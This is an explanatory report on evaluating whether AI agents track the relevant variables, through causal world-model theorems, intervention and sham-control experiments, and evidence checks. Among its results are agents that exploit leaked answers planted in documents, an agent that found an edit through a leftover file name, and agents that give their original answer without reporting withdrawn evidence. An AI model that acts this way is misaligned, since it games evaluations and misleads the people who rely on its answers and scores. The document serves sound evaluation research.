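In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to keep performing well when someone changes how its environment works. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk, and that the best policy depends on the environment. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and mixing such interventions at random. The agent finds out which change has taken place but can't retrain.

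If the agent is optimal under all such changes to all the environment's variables, its policies determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score. That model includes which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the average score. If the agent has some regret, its policies determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak causal links may then be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

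The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a robot has no camera or lamp and knows only how the warehouse usually operates, which puts the crate on the left with probability p. The experimenter tells it that, with probability q, someone has moved the crate to the right bay. The crate is now on the left with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal robot goes left until this falls below ½. If the robot switches when q reaches 0.444, the experimenter can work out that p = 0.5 / (1 − 0.444) ≈ 0.9. The experimenter can therefore recover the probability from the robot's choices even if nobody can find it in the software. With a regret of up to 0.02, the robot might switch slightly too early or too late, and the experimenter's estimate would be between about 0.88 and 0.92. A robot that always goes left would never switch, and would have high regret when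 q is large.

This strong conclusion depends on a strong assumption, that the agent performs well under every change to every variable in its environment. Few agents do, and no benchmark could test every change. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can handle fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change. The agent observes the state fully and always takes the same action for a given goal and history. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance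 of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 at depth 10,001.

The experimenter again offers the agent a choice. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a crate in 70% of attempts. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways: make 100 attempts of which at most k succeed, or make 100 attempts of which more than k succeed. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. The experimenter learns the gripper's success rate from the value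 of k at which the robot switches, without watching any attempts.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. The result therefore seems to hold approximately even when the assumption is violated, at least in small environments.

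The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. A choice between two actions shows at most which is more likely to work, and the robot can choose correctly whether the actions' chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. One-step tasks can still require tracking. To choose a bay well, for example, a robot may need to look for the crate, but it doesn't need to know how often its gripper slips.

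Knowing how an environment usually works is also different from tracking its current state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options can always get at least half of the best success rate, and nothing can be inferred from its choices. It also covers an environment in which all states look the same. An optimal agent there chooses its first action by working out which option is more likely, then moves at random until it has completed the goal. Moving at random works as well as anything else because the agent has no deadline. Its policy contains accurate transition probabilities, but the agent doesn't track the state.

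Cifuentes attributes this odd result to the goals, which refer to the environment's true states rather than the agent's observations. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He also notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

This agent has adapted to its environment without tracking the environment's state, like the mouse that learns which side the cheese is usually on. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem do have to track one thing in each episode, namely what the experimenter tells them about the change.

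The two theorems also differ in what the agent needs to know. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. In the warehouse, it wouldn't need to know whether the crate switches on the lamp through a pressure plate or whether a schedule determines both. It would need to know this if it had to cope with people moving crates by hand.

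### The betting lemma

These theorems about world models assume that an agent does well on every task in a family, but evaluators usually measure only average performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results from low average regret, using a short calculation about a single bet.

Suppose an agent has to bet on one of two outcomes. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, it wins with probability

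(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best achievable probability is ½ + m. Nayebi defines regret δ as the shortfall divided by this best value:

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An evaluator who knows the regret and the margin can therefore calculate how often the agent makes the wrong bet:

w = δ(1 + 2m) / 4m

For a regret of 0.05, the results are:

| Margin m | Chance that the better bet wins | Probability of the wrong bet |
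|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 95% | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.275 |

At a margin of 0.25, an agent with a regret of 0.05 has to recognize the better bet more than nine times in ten. At a margin of 0.05, it can be wrong more than a quarter of the time, because each mistake reduces its chance of winning only from 55% to 45%. Below a margin of about 0.026, it could choose by tossing a coin and still have a regret under 0.05. At a margin of 0.01, it could choose the worse bet every time and have a regret of only about 0.039.

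Low regret therefore requires an agent to make a distinction only to the extent that mistakes about it lower its score. If both bays usually hold a crate, a robot can score nearly as well without looking, so a good score is weak evidence that it looks.

Distinctions that rarely matter are weakly enforced too, even when each mistake is costly. Let q be the share of bets with a margin of at least m. Nayebi shows that the average probability of a wrong bet among them is at most

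average regret / (q × 4m / (1 + 2m))

With an average regret of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, this limit is 0.075 if all the bets have at least that margin, but 0.75 if only a tenth of them do. In the second case, the agent could get most of that tenth wrong and still keep its average regret at 0.05 by doing better on the other bets.

The same arithmetic explains the lamp-follower's high score. Suppose the crate is always in plain view, so a robot that looks for it always succeeds. The margin is then ½, and regret is the failure rate. If the lamp marks the wrong bay in 2% of episodes, the lamp-follower's regret is only 0.02, even though it goes to the wrong bay every time the lamp and the crate disagree. To be sure that a robot goes to the wrong bay in at most a tenth of those episodes, the evaluator would have to require an average regret of 0.002 or less. If the lamp and the crate disagreed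 in half of all episodes, a limit of 0.05 would be enough.

### What an agent has to remember

The lemma leads to a result about memory. Suppose a robot watches someone put the crate in one of the bays and close both doors. The doors look the same wherever the crate is, so the correct choice depends on what the robot saw earlier. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least m. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet in the same way, or with the same probabilities, in both cases. Whatever it does, its chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1, so its average regret over the pair is at least

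½ × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For a margin of 0.25, the minimum regret when the memory confuses such histories is one third. If this happens in 30% of evaluation cases, the average regret is at least 0.1. A robot with a lower average regret must therefore forget which bay the crate went into in fewer than 30% of cases.

This theorem, unlike those about transition probabilities, is about tracking in the ordinary sense, where a different past event leads the agent to have a different memory and take a different action. The evaluation must include enough cases where each of the two bets is clearly right, since otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same bet.

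Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related theorem for agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. They assume that two environments share a bottleneck, a state that any nearly optimal agent is likely to reach in both. The good actions at the bottleneck in one environment must be bad in the other. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in except through its own experience. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the bottleneck, T the latest step at which the theorem considers it, γ the factor by which rewards lose value per step, and g the gap in value between good and bad actions. If the agent's total reward is within

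½ × ρ × γᵀ × g

of the optimum in every environment and for every goal, then the contents of its memory at the bottleneck must differ between the two environments, at least statistically.

For example, suppose nearly optimal agents always reach the bottleneck at step 10, γ is 0.99 and g is 0.5. The theorem then requires the agent to be within about 0.23 of the optimum. If the agent is within 0.05, the theorem implies that an ideal observer who saw only the agent's memory could tell two equally likely environments apart about 89% of the time.

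Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which arm it should take, but in half of the conditions the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that commits to one of the two moves without information about the controls succeeds half the time. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times and used a probe to see whether its internal activity revealed if the controls were swapped. The table gives the probe's accuracy for visits to the fork after the first:

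| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 100% |

The agents without memory did worse than chance because many hesitated at the fork until time ran out. An agent without memory succeeded every time when it was given the state of the controls as an input. A recurrent network with the same input succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent networks' failures seem to come mostly from difficulties in training rather than missing information.

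On the first visit to the fork, the probe was no better than chance for any of these four agents, because nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped. For the same reason, no agent can choose correctly on its first visit in both versions, so none can be as close to optimal as the theorem requires. ForkWorld therefore can't strictly confirm the theorem, but agents in the experiment succeeded much more often when they could try a control, remember the result and correct themselves.

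"Memory" is also broad in both theorems, covering anything computed from the agent's history, including the complete history. A language model that rereads the full transcript before each action would satisfy the theorems even if it stored nothing else. The theorems show that the relevant difference must be present in whatever the policy acts on, but not that the agent compresses it into an internal variable.

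Yamin and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a memory contains enough information to predict what each action will do next. It assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of auxiliary goals, which success at the main task doesn't guarantee. In ForkWorld, a decoder given the memory of the recurrent network that sees only positions was wrong about the next position at the fork 17% of the time. Always guessing the most common next position was wrong 46% of the time, and the decoder did no better than this for the agent without memory.

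### What the tasks leave open

An agent's choice in an even bet on rain shows only whether it treats rain as more or less likely than not, so the choice would be the same at 60% and at 90%. Nayebi proves that optimal choices on all such bets can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. An evaluator can estimate them by offering the agent a series of lotteries with known chances and noting which ones it prefers to the bet. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average regret over those choices. With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.15.

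An agent can also succeed at these tasks without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a robot has two grippers, each of which picks up half of all crates, and every crate disappears after one attempt. In one warehouse, the grippers would succeed on the same crates, while in another, each would succeed on exactly the crates where the other would fail. Either gripper has a ½ chance of success in both warehouses, so a robot that knows these chances can plan perfectly in both. But if the left gripper has just failed, the right one would also have failed in the first warehouse and would have succeeded in the second. Nayebi shows that exact knowledge of what each action tends to cause generally isn't enough to answer such counterfactual questions, unless the outcome of every action is certain. An evaluator therefore can't infer from an agent's success at planning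 that it can, for instance, assign blame after an accident.

The most important gap is that, as Nayebi points out, no theorem can prove that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test. If the lamp and the crate agree in every task, even zero regret doesn't show which of them the agent follows.

### How this fits with underdetermination

The theorems don't contradict the underdetermination argument, because that argument depends on what agents would do in untested episodes. The theorems show that an agent with low regret over a family of tasks must make the distinctions that matter within that family. Once the family includes enough episodes in which the lamp and the crate don't match, the lamp-follower can no longer have low regret. The score is still as ambiguous as before about episodes outside the family. A robot that has learned to ignore the lamp may be following fresh tyre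 marks on the floor, if the marks and the crate always went together in the tests.

An evaluator can compare the agent's score with the best score any policy could get while ignoring the variable. A score above that limit shows that the agent depends on the variable at least some of the time, and the closer the score is to the best achievable, the fewer exceptions there can be. In ForkWorld, the limit is 50% for an agent without information about the controls, so a success rate of 88% shows that the agent used some of that information. In the original crate test, a robot can get 98% by following the lamp, so a score of 98% or lower doesn't show that a robot tracks the crate.

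Applying this to a real benchmark is harder because regret compares an agent's performance with the best achievable performance, which evaluators rarely know. A success rate of 95% may mean a regret of zero if bad luck makes the remaining failures unavoidable, or 0.05 if a perfect score is possible. Evaluators also have to estimate average regret from a sample of tasks, while the theorems assume it is known. To calculate the best score possible without the variable, they also have to know every other cue that could reveal the answer, unless they design the test so that the variable is independent of all those cues.

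## Tests that change the variable and watch the action

An evaluator can test whether the robot tracks the crate by moving the crate and, separately, switching the lamp. A robot that tracks the crate changes course when the crate moves but not when the lamp is switched. This experiment can distinguish agents whose records of ordinary runs are identical.

### Separating the crate from the lamp

Suppose the evaluator tosses one coin to decide which bay gets the crate and another to decide which lamp to light. The lamp then marks the correct bay only half the time. T, which looks for the crate, still succeeds in 95% of episodes. P, which goes to the lit lamp, succeeds only when the two coins agree, and F, which always goes left, succeeds only when the crate is on the left.

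The evaluator can also measure what each robot responds to. The effect of moving the crate is

P(goes right | do(crate = right)) − P(goes right | do(crate = left))

and the effect of switching the lamp has the same form. If T goes to the empty bay whenever it misses the crate, the results are:

| Agent | Success in the original test | Success with separate coin tosses | Effect of moving the crate | Effect of switching the lamp |
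|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0 |
| P | 98% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| F | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A short test is now enough to distinguish T from P and F. Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 episodes out of 20. The probability of this result is 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.377 for T and 20 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000019 for P or F, so it is about 20,000 times as likely for T as for either of the others. If the three robots were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this one is T rises to about 0.9999. In the original test, even a perfect score slightly lowered that probability. The clumsy lamp-follower, which no number of ordinary episodes could distinguish from T, now succeeds only about 48% of the time.

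Success rates between 50% and 95% are harder to interpret, so it helps to switch the lamp as well as move the crate. A short-sighted robot that ignores the lamp might find the crate 72.5% of the time. A robot that behaves like T in half the episodes and like P in the other half also succeeds 72.5% of the time. Moving the crate has an effect of 0.45 on both, but switching the lamp has no effect on the short-sighted robot and an effect of 0.5 on the mixed one. A better camera would help the short-sighted robot, while the mixed one needs retraining.

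Moving the crate exposes P even if the evaluator has never noticed the lamp. When a coin toss decides where the crate goes, no existing feature of the warehouse can predict its location, so every agent that relies on such a feature does badly. The evaluator would switch the lamp only if they already suspected it mattered. Moving the crate is therefore the better way to detect a problem, and changing the cues one at a time is a way to identify which cue is causing it.

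But the intervention must not create a new cue. If a forklift delivers the crate and leaves fresh tyre marks outside the bay, a robot that follows tyre marks will pass. The evaluator could prevent this by sending the forklift to both bays every time, once with the crate and once with an empty box of the same weight. The empty box is a sham control, like a placebo pill in a medical trial. A sham control keeps the form of an input but replaces its content with a matched wrong value.

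### Two kinds of lever pressing

Psychologists had to solve this problem for rats trained to press a lever for food. The same pressing can have different causes. A rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit, because earlier rewards strengthened its response to the sight of the lever.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats' lever pressing depended on the value of the food it earned. The rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food, until the rats rejected that food. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

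Two features of the design matter for tests of AI agents. Both groups of rats became ill, so sickness or a general loss of appetite can't explain why one group pressed less. The lever also produced no food during the final test. If it had, even a rat pressing out of habit could have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and stopped. The experiment would then have measured how fast the rats adapt. The robot might similarly learn during a long test that the lamps have become unreliable, so the evaluator should give no feedback between episodes or look only at the first few.

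Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses reduced their pressing after the food lost its value, while rats that had made 500 did not. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it is sensitive to the value of its outcome and habitual if it is not. More training had made the rats' pressing less dependent on the food's value, but this change was not visible in their ordinary pressing.

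### Trained agents in small mazes

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran nearly the same experiment as the one with the crate and the lamp, with agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The agents had to walk to a reward at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. The first agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated the correct arm. The second trained with every combination of floor and arm. In mazes where the floor matched the reward, both reached the reward at least 98% of the time. When the researchers set the reward's position independently of the floor, the first agent found it about half the time and the second found it 99.6% of the time.

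In this maze, the researchers could see that the floor was the misleading feature. They warn that finding such a feature may generally be much harder than discovering that the agent ignores the intended one.

Intervening mid-episode can also show where an agent stores the information that guides it. In another maze, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the far end, where the patch was no longer visible. An agent with no internal memory still reached the correct end at least 97% of the time by moving to one side of the corridor after seeing the patch and then following the wall. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, an agent with internal memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time, but the agent without memory did so in 11% of episodes with grass and 0.4% of those with sand.

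An evaluator who changed only the patch at the start would have seen both agents respond correctly, because the patch determined which wall the memoryless agent followed. That agent tracks the patch as long as nothing pushes it off course, but it took a different intervention to show that it does not remember the patch.

The most elaborate of these experiments concerns two dependences in a row. An agent starts in a room with a key and a door, and the reward is behind the door. If the door is closed, the agent needs the key, and if it is open, the agent can walk through. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors, while agent B had trained only with closed ones. Both collected the reward in about 98% of episodes or more. The researchers then set the state of the door and, separately, controlled whether the agent picked up the key:

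| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key when the door is closed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Picks up the key when the door is open | 51.3% | 99.6% |
| Gets the reward if made to pick up the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward if kept from picking up the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |

To measure how much the door affects the reward by way of the key, Déletang and colleagues combined the two dependences. For agent A this amounts to

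(0.998 − 0.513) × (0.979 − 0.497) ≈ 0.2338

and for agent B the result is 0.0014. They conclude that agent A's decision to pick up the key depends on the door and agent B's doesn't.

Agent A gets the reward in 99.5% of the episodes in which the door is open, because it doesn't need the key, so the figure of 0.2338 doesn't mean that it succeeds less often in those episodes. The calculation uses the key's average effect over open and closed doors, so it gives the key some importance even when the door is open. How often the agents pick up the key is clearer evidence. It also shows that agent A tracks the door imperfectly, since it still picks up the key in about half of the open-door episodes.

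### Editing what a language model reads

An evaluator can intervene on an agent built on a language model by editing text. The experiments in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* use short decision problems that a model must answer with one of six codes: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. The correct answer is A for the unedited problem and after an irrelevant edit. It changes to B if an edit moves the decisive reason from A to B, to veto if an edit adds a strict prohibition, and to recall if an edit adds a conflicting earlier commitment. Only the scoring program, not the prompt, contains the correct code.

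The score subtracts needless changes from correct ones:

B = P(correct action | relevant edit) − P(changed action | irrelevant edit)

A model that always answers A makes no correct changes and no needless ones, so its score for responding to reasons is 0 − 0 = 0. A model that switches to B after every edit scores 1 − 1 = 0. Only a model that distinguishes relevant edits from irrelevant ones can score close to 1.

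The main experiment scored 57,816 answers. An agent with separate modules for reasons, memories, vetoes and a persistent self-description averaged 0.93. A comparison agent that lacked these modules and chose its words more randomly averaged 0.05. When the experimenter disabled the reasons module, the score for responding to reasons fell from 0.97 to −0.04, but the veto score fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Disabling the veto module reduced the veto score to −0.01, while the reasons score was 0.98.

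This selective damage does not establish that each module controls the matching kind of decision, because the prompt also contained the rule about which module was disabled, and a model that followed that rule would produce the same pattern. The average score can also give credit to a model that ignores the edit. One of its four components tests whether the agent sticks to a long-term commitment, and the correct answer there is A both before and after the edit. A model that always answers A, like the robot that always goes left, would get full marks on that component and an average of 0.25.

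Further experiments tested four open models (three versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Mistral) and compared their accuracy with the full state to their accuracy under several controls. Each comparison covers one model, one way of prompting it and one type of task.

| Control | Average fall in accuracy | Comparisons in which accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fields that describe the state | 0.550 | 238 of 240 |
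| Insert the decisive context of a different problem | 0.895 | 240 of 240 |
| Draw answers at their usual frequencies, without the context | 0.593 | 236 of 240 |
| Remove the targeted component | 0.041 | 193 of 240 |
| Remove the decisive field completely (largest model only) | 0.961 | 60 of 60 |

Removing the targeted component had almost no effect, but completely removing the decisive field reduced the largest model's accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. The first removal presumably left the decisive information elsewhere in the prompt. An evaluator who tried only the first removal might have concluded that the models hardly needed the information. Because a small effect can mean that the intervention failed to change the variable, evaluators should check that the variable changed before drawing conclusions about the agent.

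In an experiment, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max were both 100% accurate when they saw only the decisive field, compared with 3% when they saw only the surrounding description and 21% when they saw only a suggested action drawn at the usual frequencies. But the field contained the code for the correct action, so a model only had to find and repeat it. The result shows that the answers depend on the field, but not that the models can work out what a reason or a prohibition implies.

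The models also followed the field when the experimenter inserted one from a different problem, gpt-5.4-mini 96% of the time and qwen3-max 53%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current problem reduced both figures to 3%. Without that program, gpt-5.4-mini tracked the text in the field, which is a good guide to the state of the problem only if nothing puts the wrong text there.

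In one experiment with a more realistic task, six models read 300 software bug reports and had to name the files that needed changing. A statistical model predicted their successes from measures such as their stated confidence and how consistently they answered. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.873. Adding a score for how well each model's answers followed the decisive state raised the AUC to 0.935. This suggests that the score is useful beyond artificial problems. However, part of the gain may come from overlap between the score and the definition of failure, because following a field from the wrong problem counted as a failure and the tests behind the score included such fields.

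### A correct answer and a sham one

Evaluators sometimes test for a dependence they don't want to find. For example, if the answer to a question has leaked into the documents an agent can search, the evaluator wants to know whether the agent's score depends on the leak. AcquaBench, the test introduced in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measures this by running every question under three conditions. In the clean condition, the agent can search only the benchmark's own documents. In the correct-value condition, one document also contains a sentence that states the answer. In the sham-value condition, that sentence is the same except that the answer is wrong.

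The sham condition, in which the added sentence contains a wrong answer, is necessary because adding any sentence can change how a search unfolds. In one experiment, a model failed 80 questions in the clean condition. It got 35 of them right when the added sentence contained the correct answer, and 11 right when it contained a wrong one. The wrong sentence can't have supplied those 11 answers, so comparing only the clean and correct-answer conditions would have overstated how many successes came from the leak.

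The main experiment used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and presented the documents to the agents in four formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Clean | Correct value | Sham value | Correct minus sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 19.1 |

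All three models therefore depended on the value in the added sentence. The last column combines two effects. For Llama, the correct value raised the score by 18.0 points and the sham value lowered it by 8.0. The 18.0-point rise measures how much a leak inflates the score, and the full 25.9-point difference measures how sensitive the score is to what the sentence contains.

The size of the gap also depends on how convincing the sham is. One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The sham sentence named "Oldham County", and Llama gave that answer. The procedure for choosing wrong answers matched names with names but didn't distinguish people from places. A better model wouldn't answer with a county but might still answer with the wrong person if the sham named one, and its gap would then understate how much it relies on planted answers.

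The wording of the answer can also affect the score. In a version with 38 questions, the added sentence gave the answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". Qwen2.5-32B then scored 10.5 points lower than in the clean condition. The scoring program still checked for the original wording, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently.

In another version, with 36 questions, the experimenters split the answer between two documents. For example, one document stated that a film was dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another that this key meant Sam Phillips. The correct value still beat the sham value by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. A detector that looked for a single document covering both the question and the agent's answer had worked well on the simple leaks but failed on the split ones.

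A leak can also nearly erase one model's advantage over another. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B in the clean condition but 0.6 points lower when the answers were available, and the second gap is small enough to be due to chance. Both models are small and old, though, and stronger ones may be less likely to rely on a planted sentence.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

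In AcquaBench, an agent that follows the inserted value is relying on something it shouldn't have. Zhang and Li used a similar design for the opposite purpose, to find out whether agents that analyse biological data rely on the data as they should. For each question, they chose a reference statistic in advance that determines which answer the data support. To find the gene that marks a certain type of cell, for example, they calculated how much more active each candidate gene was in those cells than in all others. They then prepared three edited versions of the data:

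- A null version shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the identifiers, which leaves the supported answer unchanged.
- A withdrawn version lacks the evidence for the answer, for instance because the experimenters deleted the gene.
- A flipped version supports a different answer, for instance because the experimenters swapped the values of two genes.

Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored in the header of a compressed file. The original files also contained precomputed summaries that would have preserved the old evidence. The researchers therefore ran every version, including the original, through the same program to remove these traces.

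The null edits changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the same agent did, with 98% agreement in both cases. The other results therefore can't be due to random variation or the editing process itself.

After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. This was partly because they had to choose one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with intact data. The credit they received for the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. In many cases, the agents had apparently noticed the missing evidence but had no way to act on it.

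The flipped data are a better test because they support one of the listed options. The agents switched to that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. To find out why, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. With the codes, the agents followed the flipped data in 93% of runs, compared with 58% on the same tasks with the real names. Evidently they could already analyse the data, but often let what they knew about the genes override the result. The codes also remove other clues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

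Keeping the original answer may not be a mistake. In one flipped dataset, the gene for a light-sensitive protein found in the eye's rod cells appeared to be most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that someone had mislabelled the gene and answered "rods", as a careful biologist might. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer didn't mention any conflict. The agents were also only slightly more likely (67%) to follow flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

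This reply answers the suggestion that the agents were usually being careful, but it leaves a more basic ambiguity, because editing a file changes what the data support without changing what is true. The rod cells of the eye still contain the protein. If the task is to report what the supplied data show, the flip changes the correct answer, and an agent that ignores it isn't tracking the evidence. An agent asked to state a biological fact is right to ignore the corrupted file, since the correct answer stays the same. The benchmark's users treat a high score as evidence that an agent can analyse data, so Zhang and Li's interpretation suits the claim they are testing. A laboratory that only wants true answers might reasonably prefer the agent that ignores the edited file.

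The most accurate agents did not depend most on the data. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly, but only 31% of its answers also passed the checks with withdrawn and flipped data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate, at 87%, but had the highest pass rate on those checks, at 56%. Haiku's lead came partly from cases where it changed its answer after data was withdrawn but did not report that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required such a report, every agent's pass rate fell to between 17% and 28%.

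The benchmark scored runs on flipped data against the original answer key, so it usually penalised agents for following the evidence. A run that followed the flipped data had only an 11% chance of outscoring one that didn't. Language models acting as judges did no better with the same key, but that chance rose above 70% when the researchers told them that matching the key was not enough.

An agent can also respond correctly to an intervention but fail the task both before and after it. In a synthetic genetics problem, the true difference between two groups was 2.40, and Claude Opus 5.5 estimated it as 1.87. When the experimenters swapped the groups, the true value became −2.40 and the estimate became −1.87. The agent had followed the swap exactly, but both estimates were outside the permitted margin, so it scored zero twice, the same as an agent that never opened the file.

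### How far the results reach

An intervention test supports claims only about the values the evaluator tried. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. When they moved the reward within that area, the agent collected it 98.6% of the time, so it was not just walking to a fixed spot. But its success rate fell to 71% when the reward was in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An evaluator who had moved the reward only within the south would not have discovered that the agent did not track it throughout the room.

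The results are also averages over many runs. AcquaBench can show that a model's score depends on a planted answer, but not that the planted answer caused a particular success, because the model might have found the answer some other way in that run. A response to an intervention also doesn't show which part of the agent carries the information. To find that out, researchers intervene on the agent's internal activity. Even a well-designed intervention on the variable doesn't rule out some proxies, because they change along with it.

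The greatest obstacle is often that nobody knows the correct response to a change. The benchmark that Zhang and Li used has 193 questions about biological data, but a single statistic could settle only 22 of them. In four of those, the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer. That left 18 questions for which Zhang and Li could change the evidence and know in advance how the answer should change.

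## Checks that the agent obtained the evidence it needed

An evaluator who can't say how the right answer should change can still check whether the agent had any way to find it. Suppose a coin toss decides which bay gets the crate, and the robot's camera points at the floor for a whole episode. The robot drives to the left bay, and the crate happens to be there. The camera's recording is enough to show that the robot couldn't see which bay held the crate and found it by luck.

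If the crate had been in the other bay, the robot would have observed the same things, so it would have acted the same way, or with the same probabilities. It therefore did not track the crate's location in this episode, even though it succeeded.

The evaluator has to consider everything that could have given the agent the information, including the absence of an event. If a buzzer sounds whenever the crate is on the right, the robot can infer from silence that the crate is on the left. The agent may also know the answer already, as Zhang and Li's agents often did, so an unopened data file doesn't show that the agent was guessing. The check works best when the variable is set anew in each episode, because the agent then can't know its value from anything it learned earlier.

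A record of what an agent observed can rule out tracking if the evidence the agent needed is missing. Finding that evidence in the record doesn't establish tracking, because a robot with a crate in full view may still follow a lamp instead.

### Readings from the same episode

*EmbodiedLab* includes this check in its score. Its simulated laboratory has 35 experiments, which an agent carries out with a robot arm and three cameras. In 30 of them the agent must determine something, such as the stiffness of a spring, and in the other five it must build the best design it can. The hidden values change each time and appear only in instrument readings. The agent receives a goal but no method, and submits one result with the readings it is based on.

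For each quantity j, the scoring program divides the error dⱼ by the largest acceptable error εⱼ, and keeps the worst ratio:

e = max (dⱼ / εⱼ)

The run succeeds if it passes every gate and e is at most 1. In one experiment, the agent has to find the bending stiffness of a metal strip and the stiffness of the clamp that holds it, each to within 0.5%. If its answers are off by 0.2% and 0.6%, the ratios of error to tolerance are 0.4 and 1.2. The larger ratio sets e at 1.2, so the run fails however accurate the answer for the strip is.

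One gate compares the readings an agent cites with the laboratory's record of its instruments, to enforce the rule that cited readings must come from the same episode. For the metal strip, the program checks that each reading is within 0.001 mm of what the display showed and that the indicator was at rest. In some experiments it also recalculates the result from the cited readings and requires the agent's answer to agree, so an agent cannot cite genuine readings and then submit an unrelated number.

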